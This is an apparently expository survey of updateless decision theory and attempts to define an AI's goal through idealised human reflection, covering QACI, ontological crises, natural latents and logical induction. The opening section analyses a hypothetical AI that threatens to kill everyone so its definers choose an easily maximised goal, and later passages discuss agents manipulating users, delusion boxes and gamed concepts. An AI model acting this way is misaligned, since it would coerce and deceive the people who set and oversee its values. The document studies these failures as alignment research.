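An updateless agent tries to raise U through everything that logically depends on its decision, including the person's thoughts if the person reasons about the agent before answering. A reader of *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* warned that the agent may therefore choose a policy that leads the person to define goodness as something easy to maximise. The reader came to see this as a strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

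The agent doesn't have to send the person a message, because it controls the person's prediction just as it controls the predictor's prediction in Newcomb's problem.

Suppose the person is choosing between two definitions of goodness. The demanding one measures how well people's lives go, and the best score the agent can achieve on it is 0.8. The easy one gives a score of 1 if the agent merely leaves people alive. Before choosing, the person predicts what the agent would do under each definition.

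| Agent's policy | Person's response | U |
|---|---|---|
| Help people under either definition | Chooses the demanding one | 0.8 |
| Leave people alive under the easy definition, kill everyone under the demanding one | Gives in and chooses the easy one | 1 |
| The same threat | Refuses and chooses the demanding one | 0 |

If the agent expects the person to give in with probability p, the threat is worth p on average, so the agent prefers to threaten when p is above 0.8. The person is in the same position as the agent that faced the blackmailer with the computer virus, and the same policy protects them. If the person would refuse regardless, the threat is worth 0 and the agent helps. But the person is human, and the agent may find that they would give in.

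One participant replied that the agent can't control a program that receives nothing from it, so the process should take no outside input and return its result blindly. The person would also have to avoid running the agent inside T, but this isn't a new kind of problem, because they would have to avoid running any other dangerous AI there too.

Christiano answered that the simulated people would eventually let the agent in, because that is how they control it. If nothing in the process depended on the agent, U would be a constant, like the one-line program that returns 1,000,000 whatever the agent does.

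The participant then distinguished the definition of utility from its value. The person writes a definition, D, without considering the agent, and U is the value of D. For example, D could be an average over all world-programs of how well people's lives go. Some of those programs contain the agent, so its actions affect the value of D but not the text. In the example above, the person would choose the demanding definition before making any prediction, and the threat would gain the agent nothing.

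This answers the objection, provided that the person can write a good D without predicting the agent, which is demanding. A prediction can depend on the agent without mentioning it, as in Nesov's version of Newcomb's problem, so someone who asks what "a powerful maximiser" would do with D may in fact be predicting the agent. Yet the person has good reason to ask, because a definition can look right and still reward solid blocks of iron instead of paperclips. They would also have to stop any simulation of Earth before the agent starts running.

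Another participant guessed that, for Christiano, the ban on considering the agent was only a safety precaution, which the simulated researchers might drop once they understood enough theory to reason about the agent safely. The protection would then depend on the researchers' judgement of when they understood enough.

One commenter described the scheme as a trade. The agent can act in our world but cares only about a number in the imaginary one. The people in the imaginary world choose that number and care about our world, but can't act in it. Ideally, the agent makes our world very good and they return a high number. On this view, they have to predict the agent's actions to know whether it has kept its side of the trade, and a threat is the agent's attempt to get better terms.

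### The 2021 revision

Christiano later changed the definition himself. A 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows, replaces the person who has an unlimited computer with a chain of future people. Someone today passes the decision to a person in a possible future, who lives in the real world under the AI's protection and can pass it on again.

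Christiano told a reader that his main concern with the 2012 version was that an AI capable of gaining power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition. Any AI that seeks power has to predict the future, and it is probably good at predicting ordinary people, so he wanted utility to depend on those kinds of predictions. Methods for eliciting an AI's knowledge might realistically obtain them too. A lesser concern was that the people in the 2012 definition live so differently from real people that they might reach bad, or at least different, conclusions. Ideally, nobody in the new process would ever notice that they were hypothetical.

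The reader doubted that the AI could predict the people at the end of the chain, who might live in a strange world that the AI considered very unlikely. Christiano wanted to delegate only to people much like those who will really exist. The reader also asked how people absorbed in their own lives could advise us on ours. Copying them into a virtual room to ask them would bring back the problem of their being aware that they are hypothetical.

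Christiano's answer was to ask people only what they want for their own future. If the AI cannot provide it, perhaps because it gained too few resources earlier, it considers a different possible future instead. But people who discover a mistake in their own past may not report it, because the AI would then choose another future and they would never exist. Christiano was not sure how to deal with this.

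The 2012 goal was suitable for UDT because its expression is complete as soon as the builders have the record. The revision also loses this property. "What people will want in ten years" has a definite value only once someone has specified how to find those people in a universe and predict them, and in the revision that specification depends on what the AI has learned about the world.

### A question, a day and an answer

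Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI) combine a real person with a goal written as mathematics. Leake took inspiration from Kosoy's PreDCA but found it hard to predict whether PreDCA's mathematics would capture the right part of the user's mind.

Before doing anything else, the AI generates a large file of random text, q, and sends it to the user's computer. The user thinks about it for a day and sends back an answer, r. Only then does the rest of the AI start to run. Its goal refers to the answers it would have received if it had sent other questions. Let R(q′) be the answer the user would have given if q′ had arrived in place of q. The first question might be "What is a utility function that represents human values?" Each answer becomes the next question:

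q_(k+1) = R(q_k).

The sequence ends when an answer opens with an agreed phrase followed by a utility function in formal mathematics. A sequence of 36,500 intervals contains a century of work, although the user in each one lives through only a day and knows about the earlier days only from the file. (Christiano had described a similar recursion, in which a person answers questions with the help of a machine that answers as the same person would, using the same machine.)

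Unlike Christiano's H, the user is part of the physical universe, so the goal must include a rule for finding q and r in a world-program. In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, Leake and Persson set out to write the whole scheme as mathematics. *The QACI alignment plan table of contents* lists locating such pieces of data, or "blobs", as a separate problem.

Locating a known string q is easier than locating a paperclip, because the builders have its exact text. It also helps if q is long. A bad decoder could "find" q anywhere by containing a copy of it, but if q is a million random bits, that decoder is at least about a million bits long. A decoder that reads q from the file on the user's computer might be much shorter, so a rule that favours short decoders would select it.

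But copies of q will also exist in the AI's memory, on the network and in backups. The rule has to pick one whose replacement changes what the user reads, and replace the bits without disturbing anything else that matters. The answer is harder to locate than the question. The real r can be found by its text, but nobody knows the text of R(q′) in advance, so the rule must locate it by where r appeared, even if the user writes a much longer file. If that location is slightly wrong, the rule returns meaningless data, which makes the next question in the sequence meaningless too.

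Leake argued that, "barring weird acausal stuff", the AI can't manipulate the user because the interval ends before the rest of the AI starts running. For an updateless agent, that exception is the objection from 2012. The user can predict what the AI will do, so the AI's policy can influence the user's answers. One person with an ordinary computer can't predict much in a day. But Leake also suggested that the files could carry software from one interval to the next, and that users could have access to a "supercalculator" for expensive programs. With these, they could study the AI almost as closely as the person with T could.

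*a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* suggests delegating even more to the past user, including the choice of decision theory and how an agent should reason about being part of its world. The AI would need to make only one decision, since that decision could be to run itself again with different inputs.

### Building the person instead of defining them

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) proposes turning H into a working program. The program would learn to imitate one person by predicting their actions, and would eventually become a digital copy that can run faster than the original. The post argues that in practice it may be very hard to build an agent that is smarter than a person and shares their values unless the agent contains such a copy.

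One danger is that predicting someone can require more intelligence than being them. A copy of a person who acts partly at random only has to produce one plausible action, while a predictor has to estimate how likely each action is. Training could therefore produce a mind that is smarter than the person and only imitates them. The proposal reduces this danger by giving the program data from the person's brain, which makes the next action much easier to predict. With fresh data, the program might only learn to detect choices the person has already made, so the trainers supply older and older data as training goes on.

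According to the proposal, its biggest obstacle is keeping the outside world out of the model. The program should only need to predict the person, so the data it receives must already contain everything about the surroundings that affects the person's actions. A similar problem arose with H, where the simplest explanation of the record was a simulation of the whole universe. The post suggests training in a very carefully constructed environment but leaves open how difficult that would be.

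A commenter asked why the builders couldn't follow Dai's 2009 plan and give an AI preferences over all mathematical structures. The commenter also suggested that there may be facts about how to turn vague wishes into definite preferences, and that a copy of a person might be unable or unwilling to discover them. The post's author replied that a person's values may be about as complex as their mind, in which case evaluating them exactly would mean running the mind. A pointer to the person would probably be much shorter than a model of them, but the author could see how to learn a model and not how to construct the pointer. The author also thought it would be enough if some of the copies could discover the facts about preferences.

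Ortega's *Universal AI as Imitation* develops a general theory of agents that learn by imitation, without taking utility as the basic definition of purpose. If a fixed computable rule generates the world, then, in an averaged sense, the agent can depart widely from what it should imitate only finitely many times.

Imitators don't need a utility definition, because they recognise paperclips in whatever way the person does. They also inherit the person's decision theory, so a perfect imitator would pay in Counterfactual Mugging only if the person it copies would.

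## Could the goal use concepts the agent learns later?

People learn what a paperclip is by seeing paperclips, and they keep the concept when they find out what steel is made of. If an agent could learn concepts this way and then apply its goal to them, its builders wouldn't have to define anything in terms of unknown physics. But an updateless agent judges every policy by a goal and a prior that its builders fixed before its first observation. According to LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, UDT "in some senses, does not learn". The agent responds to evidence, as its urn forecasts showed, but it can't change the goal and prior it used to choose those responses.

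A variation on Counterfactual Mugging shows the conflict. Suppose the agent lives in a quantum universe and has learned to recognise paperclips as patterns in a wave function. Omega asks it for 100 paperclips and explains that, if the universe had been classical, Omega would have given 10,000 paperclips to an agent it expected to hand over the 100 in a quantum one. An agent that updates has ruled out the classical universe and can ignore the offer. An updateless agent has to work out what paperclips would be in a universe without a wave function, which its learned concept doesn't cover, and how much 10,000 of them are worth compared with the 100 it would give up.

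The builders could define utility as the number of things the agent will eventually call paperclips. But the agent's policy partly determines what it learns, so the agent might score best by studying mislabelled pictures until it counts grains of sand as paperclips.

### A rule for translating goals

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that replaces its model of the world and finds that its goal has no clear meaning in the new one. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. Ontology identification becomes urgent for a learning agent when such a crisis occurs.

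His models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the old state, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the new state. The builders have given the agent a utility function U₀ for the states of its old model. De Blanc looks for a map φ from the states of the new model to those of the old one. The map may divide a new state s among several old states r, and the utility of s is then their average:

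U₁(s) = Σ φ(r | s) · U₀(r), summed over all old states r.

The map φ should depend only on how the two models work, whatever their states are called. If the models have the same structure, φ should match their states exactly. To find φ, he also uses a map in the other direction, and looks for the pair of maps with which each model best simulates the other. For example, translating a new state into the old model, taking an action there and translating the result back should give nearly the same probabilities as taking the action in the new model. The two models should also predict similar observations. He adds up the mismatches, using a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, and chooses the maps that minimize the total.

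De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The best map his program found gives the results below. The last row applies the same map to a different goal, standing at the third location of the old corridor.

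| Location in the new corridor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching location in the old corridor | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about half each | 3 | 4 |
| Utility if the goal was the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal was the third location | 0 | 0 | about 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the agent goes to the new right end, as most people would expect. It is less clear where the agent should go with the other goal, because the third location used to be two steps from the left end and one step from the right end, and no location in the longer corridor is both. The map favours the fourth location, but the builders might have preferred the third.

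### Accepting the translation in advance

An updateless agent could accept such a rule from the start. De Blanc suggested that a programmer specify the utility function in one model and have it translated to all the others "before the agent is turned on". The utility definition would then include the rule for finding φ and need no free variables. The agent would never have an ontological crisis, because its goal would already apply to every model the rule covers.

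De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It covers only finite models and takes too much computation for large ones. The computation is less of a problem for a definition, which only has to specify the best map, not find it. But his program reached several different maps from random starting points, so the definition would have to require the true optimum and include a way to break ties.

The method also assumes that both models have the same actions and observations, since it uses these to match the states of one model to those of the other. World-programs don't label actions or observations, and some don't contain the agent at all.

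Because the rule matches states by how they look and respond to the agent, it can't distinguish a good enough fake from the real thing. Suppose the new model includes a booth where a screen shows the right end of the corridor and responds to the agent's movements just as the real place would. The best map would probably match the booth to the right end, and the agent would get full utility for sitting in the booth. This is Ring and Orseau's delusion box again, even though the original goal was about a location.

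With the rule inside its goal, the agent also no longer uses concepts it has learned. The concept comes from the builders' first model and the rule extends it, as with Kosoy's glider maximiser. If the rule extends the concept badly in some universe, the agent won't switch to a better translation later.

### Concepts that survive a new theory

Translation would be safer if the builders could choose concepts that carry over to any successful theory. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when this happens. Two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain the connection between these parts with different hidden variables, called latents. Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever latent he uses.

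The theorem requires both latents to satisfy mediation, which means that given the latent, X₁ provides no further information about X₂. Alice then has her guarantee exactly when her latent also satisfies redundancy, which means that X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own. A latent that meets both conditions is called a natural latent.

Temperature is an example. If a gas has settled down in a closed container, you can estimate the temperature of the whole from a small region. Once you know the temperature, you learn almost nothing about the motion in one region from the detailed motion in a distant one. So anyone who fully explains the connection between the two regions must use a variable that determines the temperature, even if their theory of what gases are made of is unfamiliar.

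Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use X₁ as his latent. This meets the mediation condition, since someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing by seeing it again. Alice's latent must then be computable from X₁. Bob could also have used X₂, so Alice's latent must be computable from X₂ too.

The result also holds approximately. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. The two batches nearly always give the same answer. Once the first answer is known, the average uncertainty about the second is 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines the answer to within about 0.12 bits.

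A goal about a natural latent could therefore still apply after the agent replaces the theory in which the goal was first written. But natural latents don't always exist, and the guarantee requires Alice and Bob to agree on the two observables and their probabilities. If X₁ and X₂ are photographs of a drawer, a convincing fake paperclip produces the same photographs as a real one, so any latent that each photograph determines has the same value whether the paperclip is real or fake.

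Agreement like that between Alice and Bob is also hard to secure for an updateless agent. Alice and Bob have two theories of the same observations, while the agent's list contains different universes. A container of gas may behave in nearly the same way in a classical universe and a quantum one, but a universe made of a grid of cells may have nothing that corresponds to the container. The goal would still need a rule for finding X₁ and X₂ in each world-program.

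### Desirability without complete worlds

Dai's utility function scores the full history of every world-program. Abram Demski, one of the authors of *Embedded Agency*, doubts that preferences should be about complete worlds at all. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, criticised a view he called reductive utility. On this view, a possible world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and a utility function gives each world a number. If people care about beauty and the universe consists of quarks, the utility function must contain a beauty detector that works on quarks. (He also rejected the view's further requirement that the function be computable.)

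Demski preferred to start from what the agent can think about. The agent infers both tables and quarks from its experience, so it can have beliefs and preferences about either. He used a mathematical framework that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. It gives every proposition a probability and a desirability. Propositions can be about the agent's own actions, such as "I will press the button", as well as the rest of the world.

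The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives Jeffrey's equation for the desirability of a proposition p. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the different ways in which p could be true, then

Des(p) = Σ P(pᵢ | p) · Des(pᵢ), summed over all the ways pᵢ.

For two propositions A and B that can't both be true, this becomes

Des(A or B) = [P(A) · Des(A) + P(B) · Des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose A is "the factory will make steel paperclips", with probability 0.2 and desirability 10, and B is "the factory will make plastic paperclips", with probability 0.3 and desirability 0. The desirability of "A or B" is (0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 0) / (0.2 + 0.3) = 2 / 0.5 = 4. The result always lies between the desirabilities of A and B. The LessWrong post *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of someone who prefers the Museum of Jurassic Technology to the Getty Museum. For that person,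 the prospect of visiting one or the other should rank between the two.

An ordinary utility function on worlds also gives averages of this kind, but Jeffrey's equation doesn't need to start from complete worlds. Bolker's version even assumes that every proposition can be divided further, for example by adding the result of another coin toss. An agent could therefore begin with a desirability of 4 for "the factory will make paperclips" and learn the difference between steel and plastic paperclips later.

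The averaging rule doesn't determine how desirable the agent should then find steel and plastic paperclips. Desirabilities of 10 and 0 have the required average of 4, but so do 7 and 2, since (0.2 × 7 + 0.3 × 2) / 0.5 = 4. So do 1 and 6, which would make the agent prefer plastic. The rule only excludes combinations with a different average, and it allows even those if the agent also changes how desirable it finds paperclips in general. The agent therefore needs some other way to assign values to new concepts.

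An agent's preferences don't fully determine its probabilities either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the same preferences can fit two probability functions that differ on which of two propositions is more likely. Dai's theory similarly allows more than one way to divide a goal into weights and utilities.

### Kosoy's reply

Kosoy agreed that the problem of ontology is real but thought that the Jeffrey–Bolker framework offers at best a hint of a solution. A full solution would specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how observations change their desirability, and would include proofs that such an agent behaves well. Demski hoped to build on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and revising them during the calculation. Kosoy didn't think he had shown that this would work. She added that her physicalist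 theory deals with ontology while keeping a utility function, though it has the drawback of requiring the monotonicity principle.

In an earlier exchange with Demski, she defended writing the goal in everyday terms, as in her innate model. The agent learns physics as a more detailed model of how people and other familiar things behave.

Demski replied that people move between several ways of describing the world. His example was someone who values some things in the terms of classical economics and others in the terms of a hippie. The two descriptions are largely about different things, so a weighted average wouldn't combine the values properly. Reconciling them takes philosophical work, and he saw no reason to assume that this work ever ends.

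Kosoy answered that human preferences are only partly coherent and change over time. She didn't expect a mathematical theory of rational agents to explain how an economist's values combine with a hippie's. An AI should instead learn how a particular person's preferences change.

If Demski is right that the work may never end, an updateless agent's builders can't wait for the result before writing the goal. They could make the goal refer to the process by which people revise their values, as Christiano's does, but they would have to define that process in advance.

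### What remains of updateless choice?

Jeffrey's framework is also hard to reconcile with updateless choice. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* lists as an advantage that the agent can leave out anything it considers impossible. But in Counterfactual Mugging, an agent that has seen the coin land tails and drops the proposition "the coin landed heads" also drops its reason to pay Omega. One reader of the post raised this worry. To remain updateless, the agent would have to keep its old propositions, with their original probabilities, while adding new ones.

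Nesov has questioned whether an updateless agent needs expected utility. The usual case for expected utility depends on consistency between decisions. For instance, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A may pay a little for each exchange and end up with what they started with. But an updateless agent makes only one decision, its choice of policy, so Nesov sees no reason for its preferences to take the form of expected utility.

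This would give the builders more freedom than Dai's formula, but it doesn't remove the grounding problem, because a builder who ranks policies directly still has to know which of them lead to paperclips. The agent also still needs a best policy, and there may not be one if the preferences are circular.

Nesov himself thought the argument might count against updateless choice. It seems natural for an agent's separate actions to express one consistent preference, but an updateless agent's actions, such as paying Omega, may make sense only as parts of its policy.

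Demski's 2026 defence of UDT starts from the same idea of consistency. He describes an agent as a collection of decisions that share purposes and so don't normally work against each other. On his account, the best updateless policy depends on a prior that the decision problem doesn't supply. This is a serious problem if the agent's concepts change between decisions, because the prior may lack the later concepts. As one remedy, he suggests that the agent keep a prior alongside its current beliefs and be able to revise both. That would be a form of open-minded updatelessness, which LessWrong describes as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on the evidence.

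Demski also sketched a way for the agent to be uncertain about its own values. Each possibility for what it should care about is a separate interest, and the agent rejects a policy if another would be better for one interest and no worse for the others. Suppose the agent may later decide that only steel paperclips count, or that plastic ones count too. Three policies have the following scores.

| Policy | Score if only steel counts | Score if both count |
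|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

The agent rejects C because B is better on both interpretations. The agent can't use this test to choose between A and B, so it still needs some way to weigh the two concepts.

In another discussion of UDT, a commenter described the agent as choosing how much to forget. The agent picks a more ignorant version of itself and follows that version's policy. If this version knows too little, it may not have the agent's preferences in any recognisable form. But it could also pursue those preferences in different terms, as long as the original agent would still approve of following its policy.

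It is hard to decide which discoveries should be allowed to change the prior. If the coin's result can change it, the agent will refuse to pay Omega, but if nothing can, the agent has to keep the concepts its builders gave it. Many discoveries, such as the finding that iron nuclei contain protons and neutrons, provide both new concepts and evidence about which universe is real. In Demski's sketch, the answer depends on which facts the agent treats as relevant to what it should care about. An agent that treats the coin's result as relevant may reasonably refuse Omega, because it wants its utility in the real world. Demski had not worked out the details, and the builders would still have to decide which facts count as relevant.

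## How much of its goal can the agent work out?

Even if the builders have settled the prior, the concepts and the final expression, the agent can act on its goal only as far as it can connect the goal to its choices. For example, a toy utility definition might equal 1 if the agent correctly states whether the number of primes below 2^(2^100) is itself prime, and 0 otherwise. The definition is exact and has no free variables, but no physical computer could check the answer, so an agent that acts only on proofs has no basis for choosing one. An agent that can estimate should say "no", because only about one number in 10^30 of that size is prime. Christiano similarly feared that a capable AI might be unable to reason about his 2012 definition.

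Some goals are easy to calculate, such as the one in Newcomb's problem, where the program world() finishes almost at once. The goal about primes is computable in principle, but a program for it would not finish within the life of any real machine. Slepnev's P(s) and Kosoy's average over all sequences are uncomputable because both use the universal prior. Christiano's U is also uncomputable, because no algorithm can find the simplest program that fits each possible record.

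### Prices for unproved statements

In the first two cases the agent lacks only time, so it needs a way to make good guesses before the calculation ends. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) distinguish two kinds of uncertainty about what a computer will print. We may not know its input, perhaps because a coin toss determined it. Or we may know the input and the program but not have worked out the result, for example if the program checks whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd. More thinking can resolve only the second kind, which is called logical uncertainty.

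Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematical facts. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, because any statement implies a true one. A perfect reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without calculating anything.

Garrabrant and his co-authors replace this requirement with a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The price on day n is the reasoner's probability for the sentence on that day. Meanwhile, a slow process prints one theorem after another. The traders are programs that buy and sell shares based on the prices. Each must run in polynomial time, the usual standard for an efficient program.

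On any day, the theorems printed so far leave open many ways to assign true or false to the remaining sentences, and a trader's holdings have a value under each of them. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

If the market keeps pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents for later and later digits, a trader can sell one share for each digit and pay out $1 on about one in ten, for an average gain of 10 cents a share. After 10,000 digits the trader is about $1,000 ahead, and the gains grow without limit. The prices must therefore settle near 10 cents, unless some efficient method predicts the digits better.

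The market's prices also have to reflect the logical connections between sentences before anyone knows which of them are true. Suppose "this program returns 0" and "this program returns 1" are both priced at 70 cents. A trader who sells one share of each receives $1.40 and will owe at most $1, because the program can't return both. If the market repeated this mistake with endless new programs, the trader's profit would be unlimited, so the two prices must eventually add up to no more than about $1, even for programs that nobody has finished running.

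The algorithm finds such prices by working out in advance how traders would respond to them. For example, a trader might buy a share below 30 cents and sell it above. At 30 cents it does neither, so it can't make money that day. Arbital's *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor* explains that Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a standard result about continuous functions, guarantees that nearly fair prices of this kind exist for many sentences at once. The full algorithm merges all the efficient traders into one and finds prices at which the merged trader has almost nothing to gain.

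Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices become fully consistent in the limit, and that the market learns any efficiently describable pattern of truths, often long before the theorems confirm it. The market also learns to treat its later prices as more accurate than its present ones. But the guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. The algorithm also wastes enormous computing resources, and the paper calls it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

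Nothing has clearly replaced it. *Market Logic I* (2025) calls it "a somewhat plausible sketch" and points out that the prices resemble ordinary probabilities only because traders can bet on every combination of sentences formed with "and", "or" and "not". Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, presents it as one way an agent could estimate whether an unfamiliar program will cooperate before anyone has found a proof.

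### Bets on actions the agent doesn't take

A logical inductor seems to supply Dai's missing mathematical intuition, M(f, E). For a policy f and histories E, the agent could divide the inductor's probability for "the algorithm implements f and the histories are E" by its probability for "the algorithm implements f".

The first obstacle in Scott Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* resembles the spurious proof. An agent can take $5 or $10, and its utility is the amount it takes. One trader holds most of the market's money and places conditional bets, which are cancelled if their condition is false. It bets that taking $5 yields 5 and that taking $10 yields less. The agent believes the prices and takes $5. The first bet is correct and the second is cancelled, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day.

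The agent could guard against this by sometimes acting at random. It would occasionally take the $10, the false bets would lose money, and the market would correct itself. But a random act can be disastrous, and experimenting this way can also mislead the agent when others predict its behavior. Suppose the agent receives a large bonus whenever the market predicts it will take $5. The market can't predict a random act, so the bonus on a given day is the same whichever amount the agent takes. The agent's experiments therefore show that taking $10 always earns $5 more. It settles on $10, the market comes to predict this, and the agent loses the bonus.

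*Embedded Agency* gives a more familiar case, in which someone applies for a job as a security guard and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A theft on a random impulse might go unpunished because nobody could have predicted it, but an applicant with a policy of stealing would not be hired.

### Choosing from an earlier stage of knowledge

Garrabrant's second obstacle concerns updatelessness itself. Let b be a bit that the agent has calculated. A predictor knows the agent's program very well but hasn't learned b, and gives each value of b a probability of one half. The agent takes $5 or $10. It also gets a large reward, say $100, if b is 1 and the predictor expects that the agent would have taken $5 if b had been 0.

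| Policy | Result if b = 0 | Result if b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take $10 either way | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Take $5 if b = 0 and $10 if b = 1 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |

An agent that has worked out that b is 0 sees no benefit in taking $5. If it has worked out that b is 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done otherwise. So it takes $10 either way. Before calculating b, it would have wanted to commit to the second policy. Garrabrant compares this to people who keep quiet even when they have no secret, so that their silence reveals nothing when they do have one.

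If b were an ordinary coin toss, UDT would solve the problem by judging both policies from its prior. A logical inductor has no such prior to return to. A Bayesian prior assigns weights to possible worlds whose consequences are already worked out. A logical inductor's early prices are rough estimates that contradict one another, and later prices correct those estimates instead of selecting among worlds already specified in the early prices.

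Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* tries to get around this by having the agent choose a policy using the market's prices at an early stage. The policy determines how the agent will use prices from a much later stage. Suppose Omega replaces the coin in Counterfactual Mugging with the 87,653rd digit of π and asks for $100 if the digit is odd. The early market gives "odd" a probability of about one half, so being willing to pay is worth $4,950, as before. The agent therefore pays, even though the later prices reveal the digit.

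The method works only if the digit is too hard for the early market. For an easier digit, the builders would have to stop the market sooner, when its other prices are worse. Demski speaks of "the chaos of a too-early market state" but offers no rule for choosing the stage. A commenter on the post wrote that an agent that ignores too much of its knowledge may give up control to beings that we don't think exist, while one that uses too much may miss chances to cooperate with agents in other universes.

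The choice of stage matters especially for a goal about the outside world. If a market's prices haven't settled on a digit of π, they probably haven't settled on which decoders find paperclips in a wave function either. The agent would then choose its policy using early guesses about what its utility definition refers to. Later prices can correct those guesses only as far as the chosen policy allows.

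Demski's method also fails outright in one case, where a troll blows up a bridge exactly when the agent crosses it as an experiment. By an argument from Löb's theorem, the agent eventually concludes that crossing is always a mistake, and from then on it crosses only as an experiment. Stopping the market earlier delays this failure but doesn't prevent it, as long as the stopping point keeps moving later as the agent gets more computing power.

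Another approach is to find a market that does have a prior. A universal inductor is roughly a logical inductor that is given no theorems and keeps its prices consistent throughout, so an agent could use it as a prior to judge policies, as UDT does. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains that this isn't enough, because the agent becomes updateless about which logical theory is true but not about the results of computations. All consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic give the same 87,653rd digit of π, even though they may contradict one another about statements that Peano arithmetic can't settle.

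In *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018), Demski judged that combining the original idea with logical induction "is difficult at best, and may be outright impossible". More recent work has shifted towards asking how much updatelessness to want. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) treats UDT as an extreme case in which the demand for consistency conflicts with learning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents keep their properties over time, and sketches basic results for several versions of UDT that maximise expected utility. Garrabrant's agent lacks this stability, since it would rather bind itself in advance than go on choosing as it does. Open-minded updatelessness gives up part of the original ideal, and so does Kosoy's agent, which pays Omega only if each round uses a new mathematical fact.

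### The button that can always wait

With a goal that no program can compute, even unlimited time may not be enough. In the procrastination paradox, which Kosoy discusses in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, an agent can press a button on any day. Its utility is 1 if it ever presses the button and 0 if it never does. The agent loses nothing by waiting until tomorrow, because it can press the button then for the same utility. That is true every day, but if the agent always waits, it ends up with 0, although no single delay was a mistake.

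An agent that chooses its whole policy at once can pick "press on day 1", but it may not be able to evaluate other policies. For example, "press on day n if a certain program halts after exactly n steps" scores 1 if the program halts and 0 if it runs forever, and no algorithm can tell which for every program. Watching may not reveal the score either, because after a million days without a press, the program could still halt or could run forever.

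Kosoy blames the utility function. Write a history as a sequence of bits, with a 1 on each day the agent presses the button:

pressed on day 1 only: 1000…

pressed on day 2 only: 0100…

pressed on day 3 only: 0010…

These histories converge to 0000…, in which the agent never presses it, because they agree with that history for longer and longer. Their utilities are all 1, but the utility of the limit is 0. Kosoy proposes to allow only upper semicontinuous functions. This means that whenever histories h₁, h₂, … converge to h,

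lim sup U(hₙ) ≤ U(h).

The condition lets utility jump up at the limit but not down. For the button, it would require 1 ≤ 0, so it excludes that utility function. Kosoy stated that the condition resolves the paradox in a precise sense due to Yudkowsky, but left out the proof.

The builders can repair the goal by making utility fall with delay. If pressing on day t has utility 0.99^t, the utilities shrink towards 0, which matches the utility of never pressing, and the agent should press at once. An upper semicontinuous utility function always has a best history, but without that condition there may be no best choice. For example, if pressing on day t has utility 1 − 1/t and never pressing has utility 0, pressing on any given day is worse than pressing a day later.

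Kosoy's condition excludes any goal that something should happen eventually, no matter when, such as pressing the button at some time. It allows the goal of never pressing the button, because the limit then has the higher utility. No program can compute either goal for every history, because it would have to look at infinitely many days. Since the condition allows one of them, it is weaker than computability.

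Demski wants to keep such wishes. He aims to cover every preference that a coherent agent could have, to avoid ruling out some that people do have. As part of his wider case for valuing propositions instead of complete worlds, he argued that the agent only needs an expectation that it can revise, and doesn't need to compute the utility of an endless history. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 2^−(t+1) to pressing on day t, starting from day 1, and one half to never pressing. Its expected utility from waiting then changes as follows.

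| Days passed without a press | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of ever pressing | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/9 | 1/1,025 |

Pressing now is worth 1, so the agent presses immediately. Demski didn't claim this solves the paradox, since it assumes the agent already has sensible beliefs about its own future. He also thought that no test can show in general that an agent will procrastinate forever, so people would have to judge this from its behaviour and tell it to press the button.

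Kosoy replied that the expectation may be uncomputable too. Suppose someone picks a program at random, as for the universal prior, and presses the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. The agent can calculate the probability that the person presses the button on any given day, but the probability that they ever press it is Chaitin's constant, Ω, the total weight of all programs that halt. No program can compute Ω to arbitrary precision. An agent with this belief can't work out what waiting is worth, although it can still tell that pressing now is worth 1.

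### Universes with a halting oracle

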